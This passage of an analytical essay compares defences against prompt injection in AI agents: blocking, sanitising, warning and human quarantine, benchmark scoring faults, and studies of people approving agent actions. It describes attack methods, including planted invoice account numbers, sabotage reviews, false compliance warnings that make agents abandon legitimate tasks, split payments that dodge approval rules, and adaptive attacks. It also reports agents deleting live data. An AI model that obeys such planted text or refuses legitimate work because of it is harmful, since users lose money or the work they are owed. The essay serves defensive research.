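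The sanitiser still beats the detector on every measure with every model. But it now lowers GPT-4o's benign utility by about 15 points instead of nine. Most of that loss comes from the team chat, where benign utility fell from 92.1% to 60.3%. Utility under attack also fell there, from 65.1% to 54.3%. An agent in that chat would therefore have finished more tasks with no defence, but the attacker would have succeeded in 60.6% of tests.

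Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the sanitiser when there was no attack. They attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the sanitiser removing something the agent needed. That may be right, but agents also make mistakes without a sanitiser, so the count doesn't explain why benign utility fell. It may have fallen because the sanitiser writes out every tool output again and makes small changes that confuse the agent.

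Marking costs little utility but is unreliable as protection. It cut GPT-4o's attack success rate by almost half and did nothing for Qwen3 32B.

The sanitiser is also slow. On the benchmark's tasks without attacks, GPT-4o took 511 seconds alone and 1,697 seconds with the sanitiser. A small classifier like ProtectAI's should add much less time.

### Making the task fail on purpose

AgentDojo treats utility under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service, meaning attacks that aim only to stop a system from doing its job. Blocking is weak against these attacks because the agent loses the useful content along with the planted text. That text only has to look suspicious to be blocked, as with the invoice, so an attacker could use an old, famous injection that no current model would follow.

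Suppose a user asks an agent to book the best-reviewed hotel in a town. The owner of a second-rate hotel posts a review containing an obvious injection on a better hotel's page. If the defence blocks the page, the agent will miss the better hotel. A sanitiser could remove the review and leave the rest of the page intact.

A better detector makes this sabotage more reliable. If the detector catches every injection, an attacker can make any task fail if the content it needs is in the same tool output as text the attacker can write. AgentDojo is a hard test for blocking because it always puts the planted text in the output of a tool the task requires. Blocking does less harm when the task doesn't depend on any single output. For example, an agent comparing paper prices on 30 websites might lose one page with little effect on the result.

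The benchmark's figures are weaker evidence for this argument than they first appear. In the 2024 results, utility with the detector fell from 41.5% without attacks to 21.1% with them, as the argument predicts. In the side-by-side runs, it fell only from 40.5% to 32.0%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected AgentDojo so that the planted text no longer overwrites things like the bill, and in that version utility fell from 41.1% to 39.7%. Even without attacks, the detector stopped so many harmless tasks that attackers had little left to disrupt, and it missed some of the attacks.

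Attackers can also make a task fail when nothing blocks the input. Debenedetti and colleagues tried several texts meant only to make GPT-4o give up, and found that an ordinary injection disrupted the user's task at least as well. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) tested a subtler method on newer models by adding false compliance warnings to material that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. Xiao counted how often an agent completed a task without the warning but not with it.

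| Model | Tasks lost with the ordinary prompt | Tasks lost when told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the clean tasks under both prompts, so a test without attackers would not have revealed the cautious prompt's drawbacks for that model. Some of GPT-5.4's losses may be ordinary failures, since the cautious prompt also lowered its success on clean tasks, and Xiao ran each task only once.

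The sanitiser might not help against a false warning, because its prompt targets text unrelated to the user's request, and a notice that an invoice is under a legal hold is related to paying it. Agents in Xiao's experiment did better when Xiao told them to compare any warning with the official records and labelled each piece of text by how far they should trust it. On 15 document tasks with a false warning, Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate rose from 13% with the cautious prompt to 100%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro's from 27% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. The labels were always correct because Xiao supplied them, whereas a real system would have to work out which sources to trust.

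### What differs between the two defences

In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison, their sanitiser worked better than AgentDojo's detector. This result can't show that rewriting works better than blocking, because the two defences differ in more than how they handle suspicious inputs. The detector is a small classifier that never sees the user's request, whereas the sanitiser is a large language model that does. The sanitiser also rewrites every output, while the detector acts only on outputs it flags.

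The choice of detector matters a great deal. AgentDojo uses the second version of ProtectAI's detector, which did badly on harmless outputs in Liu's test, whereas some of the 15 detectors tested would stop hardly any tasks. The last column below shows the share of AgentDojo's injected outputs that each detector caught when Liu set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks stopped | Injected outputs caught |
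|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small version (2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

All five rows use the same response to a flag. If Bhagwatkar and colleagues had used the Horizon-Labs detector, blocking might have barely reduced benign utility, and the sanitiser would then have been the worse choice when there was no attack.

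These newer detectors could still do badly elsewhere. Liu used fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper limits. Performance also varies widely with the kind of text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, while Horizon-Labs caught 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu argues this is because a detector works on inputs in the same form as its training data. PIGuard was trained on complete BIPIA inputs, and Horizon-Labs on text resembling agents' tool outputs.

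τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, shows how a bad detector can make blocking look hopeless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attacks that try to steal data. With the ProtectAI detector, no attack succeeded, but GPT-4o completed only 6.9% of tasks without attacks, compared with 51.7% undefended and 59.1% with the sanitiser. According to Liu, the same detector flags 66.9% of τ-bench's harmless outputs. The attacks failed partly because the agent could barely do anything.

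Blocking doesn't always lower utility under attack. *ContextLure* (2026) tested five defences on AgentDojo, and a detector gave the highest utility under attack, 28.2% compared with 18.5% with no defence. None of the five was a sanitiser, so the result doesn't show how blocking compares with rewriting.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to give agents the same detector and vary only whether the defence blocks or rewrites what it flags. *No More, No Less* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, comes closest. It uses the same detector and rewriter prompts in two defences, one that rewrites every tool output and one that rewrites only those the detector flags. This isolates the effect of rewriting everything, but it doesn't test blocking because both defences rewrite.

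The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, since products such as Mastra's already let a developer switch the response while keeping the detector. It would need one agent, one set of tasks and one detector whose verdicts the researchers record. They could then compare five conditions:

- pass every output unchanged
- replace a flagged output with a notice and let the agent continue
- end the run when the detector flags an output
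- sanitise only flagged outputs
- sanitise every output

The researchers should run each task several times, because results for the same agent can vary by several points between runs. Some attacks should appear in outputs the task needs and others in outputs it doesn't. The harmless material should also include many instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of shopping, programming and everyday tasks, might suit this comparison better than AgentDojo, because *StepGuard* (2026) says it has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties.

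Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitiser could serve as the detector, because it already returns a verdict on each output. They report that on AgentDojo it missed 0.47% of attacks and had no false positives. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the two harmless tasks that failed because the sanitiser removed something. If the false positive rate really is close to zero, blocking on that verdict would barely affect harmless tasks, so GPT-4o would complete about 83% of them, compared with 68% when the sanitiser rewrites everything. Under attack, GPT-4o might complete no tasks with blocking, but would still complete about 68% with rewriting.

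With those figures, blocking completes more tasks overall unless attacks appear in more than about 18% of them. Few agents are attacked nearly that often. Sanitising only flagged outputs could do better than either method, completing about 83% of tasks without an attack and perhaps 68% with one. These are estimates from published averages, not measured results, but they suggest that much of the drop in completed tasks under sanitising comes from rewriting outputs that nobody had reason to suspect.

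Rewriting flagged outputs can also weaken security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give two examples of attacks that got past the sanitiser even though it had flagged the outputs as unsafe. In one, it removed an obvious piece of planted text but left another. In the other, it detected disguised text, converted it into plain English and passed it on, which made the attack easier for the agent to read. Blocking the flagged outputs would have stopped both attacks. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but a researcher with the full logs could count the cases without running new tests.

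### Agent Security Bench and faulty scoring

Agent Security Bench, another widely used benchmark, has 400 tests in which an agent plans a task in at least two steps and picks tools for each. Some of the available tools belong to the attacker, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses one. The sanitiser did less well here. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from about 68% to 16.3% but also lowered benign utility from 72.8% to 64.3%.

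Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 16.3% to the benchmark. Several of the attacker's tools do something harmless or return harmless-looking text, so the sanitiser finds nothing to remove, but the benchmark still counts any use of them as a successful attack. Their objection to the scoring is fair, but it's also true that a sanitiser that checks only a tool's output can't detect whether the agent should have used the tool.

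A second fault affects the undefended figure. The benchmark adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection at every step, even if the agent didn't choose it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose freely, its attack success rate fell to 9.3% without a defence and 2.6% with the sanitiser. The correction made much less difference to Llama 3.3 70B, whose undefended rate fell from 62.6% to 52.9%.

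The utility scores are no more reliable. Agent Security Bench's tools return the same text whatever input the agent gives them, and an agent passes by using the right tools in any order. Llama 3.3 70B called every available tool at every step and scored 100%. The study also includes no blocking defence on this benchmark, so these results can't be used to compare blocking with rewriting.

AgentDojo's faults do affect that comparison. Some of its tests overwrote content that the task needed, and some were too strict about what counted as success. In one, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice, and the code checks that Alice has received exactly one new message. If the attacker also gets the agent to send Alice a link, the test marks the user's task as failed even though Alice has the summary.

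Correcting both faults raised the undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. With the sanitiser, utility rose from 68.0% to 72.6%, so the sanitiser's advantage shrank from 7.1 percentage points to 0.4. At least for GPT-4o, then, the claim that sanitising helps an agent finish its work under attack depends heavily on the original scoring. The sanitiser still stopped nearly every attack, whereas 34.3% succeeded against the undefended agent. With Qwen3 32B, the sanitiser kept a clear advantage in utility after the corrections, at 63.0% compared with 47.6% for no defence.

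The second change may not have been a correction. Alice ends up with both the agent's summary and the attacker's link, and a user might not call that a success. The stricter check was closer to the original definition of utility under attack, which excluded runs with harmful side effects.

A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility. With GPT-4o, 8.3% of its basic attacks succeeded with no defence, 3.1% with the ProtectAI detector and 0.3% with the sanitiser. None of its supposedly stronger attacks succeeded against either defence. On their own, these results make blocking look about as good as rewriting, and they don't show how much legitimate work blocking prevented. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench.

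### Stronger attacks

A defence's results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who can try something else. When they introduced AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they intended others to add new attacks to the framework. In their own tests on an undefended GPT-4o, attacks with the same goals succeeded between 3.7% and 57.7% of the time, depending on which of four phrasings was used.

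Researchers have mostly reused the standard attacks, which contain recognisable tags and phrases. A defence can end up fitted to that wording. Lim and colleagues' defence, for example, has a rule for AgentDojo's own template. An attack success rate of zero may mean only that the defence detects the benchmark's wording.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their sanitiser against progressively harder attacks on the team chat tasks. They began with a standard attack. Where it failed, they tried attacks that looked less like injections, and where those failed too, another AI model revised the attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. The attack success rate against the sanitiser rose from 0% to 12.5% after the second stage and 30% after the third. Against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, the rate rose from 8% to 75.5%.

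Both of these defences rewrite the input, and the experiment had no blocking defence, so it doesn't show whether blocking holds up better. It might, because a blocking defence only has to notice that something is wrong, while a sanitiser also has to find every harmful part. An attacker could still try to write text that raises no suspicion, and if that worked, it wouldn't matter whether the agent was set up to block or rewrite.

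In the cost model's invented case, rewriting was better than blocking only if fewer than 10% of attacks survived. Far fewer than 10% of AgentDojo's standard attacks survive the sanitiser, but far more than 10% of the adaptive attacker's do. The comparison is loose because the 10% limit applies to single flagged inputs with invented losses. Even so, a company that expects persistent attackers should not choose rewriting based on a 0% score from a fixed test.

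*AutoDojo* found the same problem across many defences. It improves its attacks using only whether the last attempt succeeded, which a real attacker could often observe, and it needs few attempts. Even so, it raised attack success above the level measured in fixed tests for many defences that had looked strong. The defences held up best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do, as in "Pay invoice 4471, €1,200, to the printer's usual account", because this leaves an attacker little to influence. Attack success rose sharply, even against strong filters, on open-ended tasks such as "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", which leave an attacker much more to influence.

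### Models that resist more attacks

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and injections succeed far less often against newer models, even without a defence. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised, You'd Never Know*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Competitors had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user, so these rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's.

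A low attack success rate per attempt doesn't make an agent safe from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan reports that competitors kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end of the competition.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between the detector and the sanitiser on 2026 models, so it is uncertain whether the ranking still holds. The best hint is *AutoDojo*'s test with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted most fixed attacks without a defence and completed far fewer harmless tasks with PIGuard in place. PIGuard raised many false alarms in Liu's test, so a better detector would probably have reduced task completion much less. But as models improve, the defence has fewer successful attacks left to prevent,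 while each false alarm does as much harm as before.

In the cost model's invented case, letting a flagged input pass cost 8.26 because the agent obeyed every injection. If the agent obeys only one in 20, passing costs 0.41 and blocking still costs 0.92, so a company would do better to ignore this detector than to block the inputs it flags. Rewriting flagged inputs would still be the best response, at a cost of about 0.11 with the better rewriter and 0.17 with the poorer one. This assumes the agent resists attacks that survive rewriting as well as it resists the rest, which probably isn't true if those attacks are subtler.

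## How well people review what agents ask them to approve

None of the benchmark comparisons tested quarantine, because they included nobody who could release a held input. The cost model included hypothetical reviewers, who were assumed to miss either 5% or 20% of attacks. Real people did much worse in several 2026 studies that measured how often they approve harmful requests from agents. Most of these studies concern checks on an agent's actions, not its inputs.

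### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before running a command. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated classifier would replace most of these requests, and described an experiment comparing the two.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the routine one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

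The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 937 dangerous commands, of which testers approved 800 and rejected 137. Testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. If the classifier had held the commands it flagged and let these testers decide, they would have released 800 of them, and the share of dangerous commands stopped would have fallen from 89% to 13%. If the testers had instead reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, that share would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

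With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but there are bigger problems with what the figure measures. Each tester met one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The results also cover only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the testers or the classifier were better at letting harmless work through. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, so it had a reason to publish a result like this one.

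### How far this applies to held inputs

Unlike the testers, people who review quarantined mail know that a filter flagged it, and they also see attacks more often. In the cost model's hypothetical case, 8% of flagged inputs are hostile, while a tester who saw 50 prompts saw one dangerous command, or 2%. Each prompt also delayed the testers, who were trying to finish some coding. Reviewing quarantined mail similarly delays an employee who is waiting for the agent to pay an invoice, but not a security specialist.

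Other differences suggest quarantine could be harder. The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, whereas the planted line in the printer's email is hidden in white type, and a new account number looks routine even when visible. People at work also don't usually think anyone is evaluating them. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than someone spending their employer's money.

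The 13.6% is therefore a reason for caution about quarantine, but it doesn't estimate how well quarantine works. In the cost model's invented case, quarantine with a reviewer who misses 86% of attacks costs about 7.7 per flagged input, compared with 8.3 for letting everything pass and 0.9 for blocking. If the reviewer misses 95%, as the testers did late in a session, quarantine costs 8.4, which is more than having no defence because the company also pays for the reviews.

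If a harmless input is worth ten times as much, quarantine is better than blocking even with the average tester as reviewer, with a loss of 8.1 compared with 9.2. But the weaker of the two invented rewriters has a loss of only 2.6.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also published figures from ordinary use of Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in Python or a similar language, so they allow almost anything.

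People may review a few meaningful items better than many small ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to confirm actions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

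Another possible explanation is that people approve most prompts because most are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, so an approval rate of 97% could even mean that users are too strict.

 

The approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. The experiment is stronger evidence, because every tester saw a command that should have been rejected and most approved it. It can be true both that most prompts are harmless and that people approve them carelessly, since people probably learn to click without reading after a long run of harmless prompts.

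The rejected plans are harder to interpret because plans differ from permission prompts in what they show as well as how often they appear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give people much more to judge. Users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and the 39% includes disagreements of every kind. Nobody seems to have tested how many people notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

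Some users who switch off approval prompts still oversee their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt their agents more often. That may work for code, which a programmer can watch and correct, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has sent a bank transfer.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier did the checking.

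This fits the experiment's result, but the evidence is observational. Users chose how to run their sessions, and people working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was risky. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. The flagging could also have distorted the comparison. If the safety systems flagged sessions in which the classifier had stopped a dangerous command, those sessions would increase the total without adding harm, lowering the classifier's percentage. A fair test would randomly assign similar users to the two modes and count harm in all their sessions.

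### Why review failed in reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. Some reports involved both.

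The uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A quarantine notice that shows only the sender and subject has the same fault.

These reports can show how review fails but not how often, because a user who reads an approval prompt and rejects it has no damage to report. The agents and the software around them also contributed to most cases, so better review alone would not have prevented them all.

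Zhong and colleagues propose asking users later and less often. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user reviews them all at once. The agent still needs the user's permission before reading something sensitive, such as a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision.

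### Showing the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what an approval prompt should show. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

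Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
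| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design put a plain statement above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that supported it. Reviewers still had to judge whether the request broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each design. The last two designs did equally well when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

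With these error rates, the loss from quarantine in the invented case would be about 5.1 per flagged input using the short description and 2.6 using the best design, if the loss from reviewing is the same. Blocking would still have a lower loss, at 0.9. If harmless inputs were worth ten times as much, the loss would be 3.8 with the best design and 9.2 with blocking, so the wording of the request could matter a great deal to a company that can't risk losing mail.

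Real reviewers would probably do worse, because far fewer than half of the requests they see would be unsafe. Hossain and colleagues also warn that reviewers may trust a confident statement that is wrong. Their system builds its statements from recorded events and never from the agent's own account, which an attacker might have influenced.

### Asking less often

Asking fewer questions should help if reviewers are tired, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

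One group had to review every action, and they approved 40% of the seven unrequested ones. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and passed the other ten on for review, including all seven unrequested ones. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for the first, but approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, postponing the decision, and later approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That figure partly reflects who was answering, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But the group also blocked less unrequested activity overall than the group that approved everything by hand. All three groups reported feeling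 in control.

Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The unrequested item was a lounge pass, not an attack, and some participants may have wanted it. But the study shows that a person can read a prompt, understand it and still approve something nobody asked for, a problem that reducing the number of prompts doesn't fix.

Reducing the number of approval prompts can also create gaps. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval rules for agents and found that fewer prompts help only if the ones that matter remain. In one test, an attacker split a payment into small pieces, none of which triggered a prompt. The attack succeeded every time unless the rules also limited the total.

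Attackers can also take advantage of a reviewer who gets too many prompts. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the defence sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but Anthropic's testers rejected only about one dangerous command in six even when they were fresh, so an attacker may have a good chance against real reviewers without flooding them with harmless actions.

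### Alerts and overconfidence

A quarantine notice interrupts someone to tell them that something may be wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested similar interruptions on 303 people who worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases when they saw a single warning at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped their work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%.

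The alerts worked best when checking was easy. For answers from a web search, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. For email, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. An employee who has to work out whether a supplier has really changed banks is closer to the email case. Some people also trusted the agent more because of the alerts, which they took as a sign that the system was protecting them.

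Confidence was just as poor a guide in *Looks Fine to Me*. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The faulty code passed the basic checks provided, and the programmers knew that those checks didn't cover everything. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

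Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking would have caught more faults. But they also went without typing for a larger share of the tasks where they dealt with the fault, which may mean they were reading and thinking, and a defence that measured only clicks would not record that.

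Participants seemed to become more careful after seeing a task fail, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an openly failed task, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who catches an attack in the morning may be no more alert than usual by the afternoon.

### When to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025; presented at the CHI conference in 2026) calculates when users should check an agent's work. Each check takes time, but so does discovering a mistake late, because the user has to find the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent repeats everything after it. The method estimates the chance of a mistake at each step and places checks to minimize the expected total time.

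In one study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking the agents' work along the way, rather than once at the end, cut the average time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Each check also took 38% less time because there was less to look through. Mistakes the agents made early took about 29% less time to deal with, but late ones took 4.5% more.

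An input check comes early, before the agent has used a false account number in later steps. But Zhou and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes, which the agent could always correct by repeating its work. Repeating the work doesn't recover money paid to a thief. Someone has to check an irreversible action before it happens, even if the calculation would put the check somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

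### A held invoice that someone can judge

Suppose an employee has to decide whether to release the printer's email from quarantine. A notice that reads "Suspicious message from your printing firm. Release?" gives them almost no information to base the decision on. They know the firm and are expecting the invoice, so they will probably release it.

A better request would show the task the employee gave the agent, the passage that triggered the filter, and the printer's account number from the company's records next to the one in the email. It should also give the phone number the company already had for the printer. The employee could then see that the account numbers differ and would know whom to call.

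The consequence is harder to show, because the agent hasn't read the email yet. A separate copy of the agent, with tools that only record what it tries to do, could read the email first. Ordinary software could then compare the attempted payment with the supplier's record and report, "Releasing this email would send €1,200 to an account we have never paid." Nobody seems to have tested this with reviewers. Even if the copy did nothing harmful, the email might still be unsafe, because the real agent might behave differently. The request should also show whether anyone could reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts.

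If reading the request and phoning the printer takes ten minutes, an employee with an hour a day can handle six held inputs. The company imagined earlier would have about 100 a day to review. To get down to six, it would have to cut its detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.06% or hold only inputs that could lead to a payment or something equally serious. Anthropic makes a similar exception to its own automation by advising users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the largest payments, a company could also ask a second person to review the request, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests for consequential actions.

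The company can test its reviewers with Anthropic's method. It could occasionally put a fake invoice with a planted line into quarantine, make sure that releasing it does nothing, and tell the reviewer afterwards what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% after seeing their results, although practice may explain some of the improvement. The tests would have to continue because alertness fades, and they should be rare enough that reviewers don't start treating every real attack as another test.

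## What deployed AI agents do with suspicious content

Most makers of widely used agents combine several measures instead of asking a person to judge every suspicious input. One part of a product may only warn about something that another part would block. The table sorts the main measures by what happens to the suspicious item.

| Product and measure | What happens to a suspicious item | Response | Error rates the maker gives |
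|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, scan of tool outputs | The agent receives it with a warning | Warn | None |
| Claude Code, check on actions | The action doesn't run, and the agent receives a refusal | Block | 0.4% of ordinary actions blocked, 17% of overreaching ones missed |
| Gemini in Google Workspace, content filter | Gemini answers without the email or file | Block | None |
| Gemini in Google Workspace, link removal | A placeholder replaces the link in Gemini's reply | Rewrite | None |
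| Chrome's agent, check on actions | The action doesn't run, and the agent receives feedback | Block | None |
| Microsoft's Spotlighting | The model receives all outside text with marks added | Warn | Only in a research paper |
| Microsoft's mail filter | The email waits for an administrator | Quarantine | None |

### Claude Code's warning

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) recorded that Claude Code needed the user's approval to edit a file or run a command. In its newer auto mode, software replaces most of these approval requests. Anthropic made this mode the default in August 2026, partly because its paid testers had approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

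In Claude Code's auto mode, a program called a probe scans whatever the agent's tools return, including files, web pages and command output. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, if some text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. The agent then receives the warning and the complete text.

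A mistaken flag therefore doesn't remove anything the agent needs. This matters for coding agents because programmers often work with text that looks hostile, such as security manuals or test files full of sample injections.

False warnings can still do harm. An agent that believes one may refuse to pay a genuine bill, much as Xiao's cautious agents abandoned legitimate tasks after reading false compliance notices. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that caused harmless, system-generated updates to trigger injection warnings. In its descriptions of auto mode, Anthropic doesn't report how often the probe is wrong or how much its warnings help.

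In the cost model's invented case, a warning that stopped half of the successful attacks would halve the cost of letting a flagged input pass. That cost would then be 4.13 for an agent that otherwise obeys every injection and 0.21 for one that obeys only one in 20, compared with 0.92 for blocking the input. A warning therefore suits a model that already resists most injections, especially if something else checks what the agent does next.

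### Checking actions without reading the source

In Claude Code, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks shell commands, web requests and most other risky actions before they happen. Reading files needs no check because it changes nothing. Most edits inside the project folder are also exempt, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo a bad change.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool outputs so that planted text can't reach it. If the agent tries to follow a web page's instruction to send a file of passwords to a stranger's server, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can detect that the user didn't request the action.

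The invoice is harder for the classifier, which would receive the employee's request to pay the printer and a proposed transfer of €1,200 to some account. Neither shows whether the account number came from the real invoice or the white line, so the classifier would have to allow both payments or block both. Anthropic accepts this kind of weakness to keep hostile text away from the classifier. CaMeL avoids it by tracking where each value came from.

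A company could fill this gap with its own software. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, describes how a developer's program can attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. The program could look up the printer's usual account and state in the note whether the invoice matches it.

### Two stages of checking

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons before giving a final answer. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

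| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Because the sample included only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The figures come from a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

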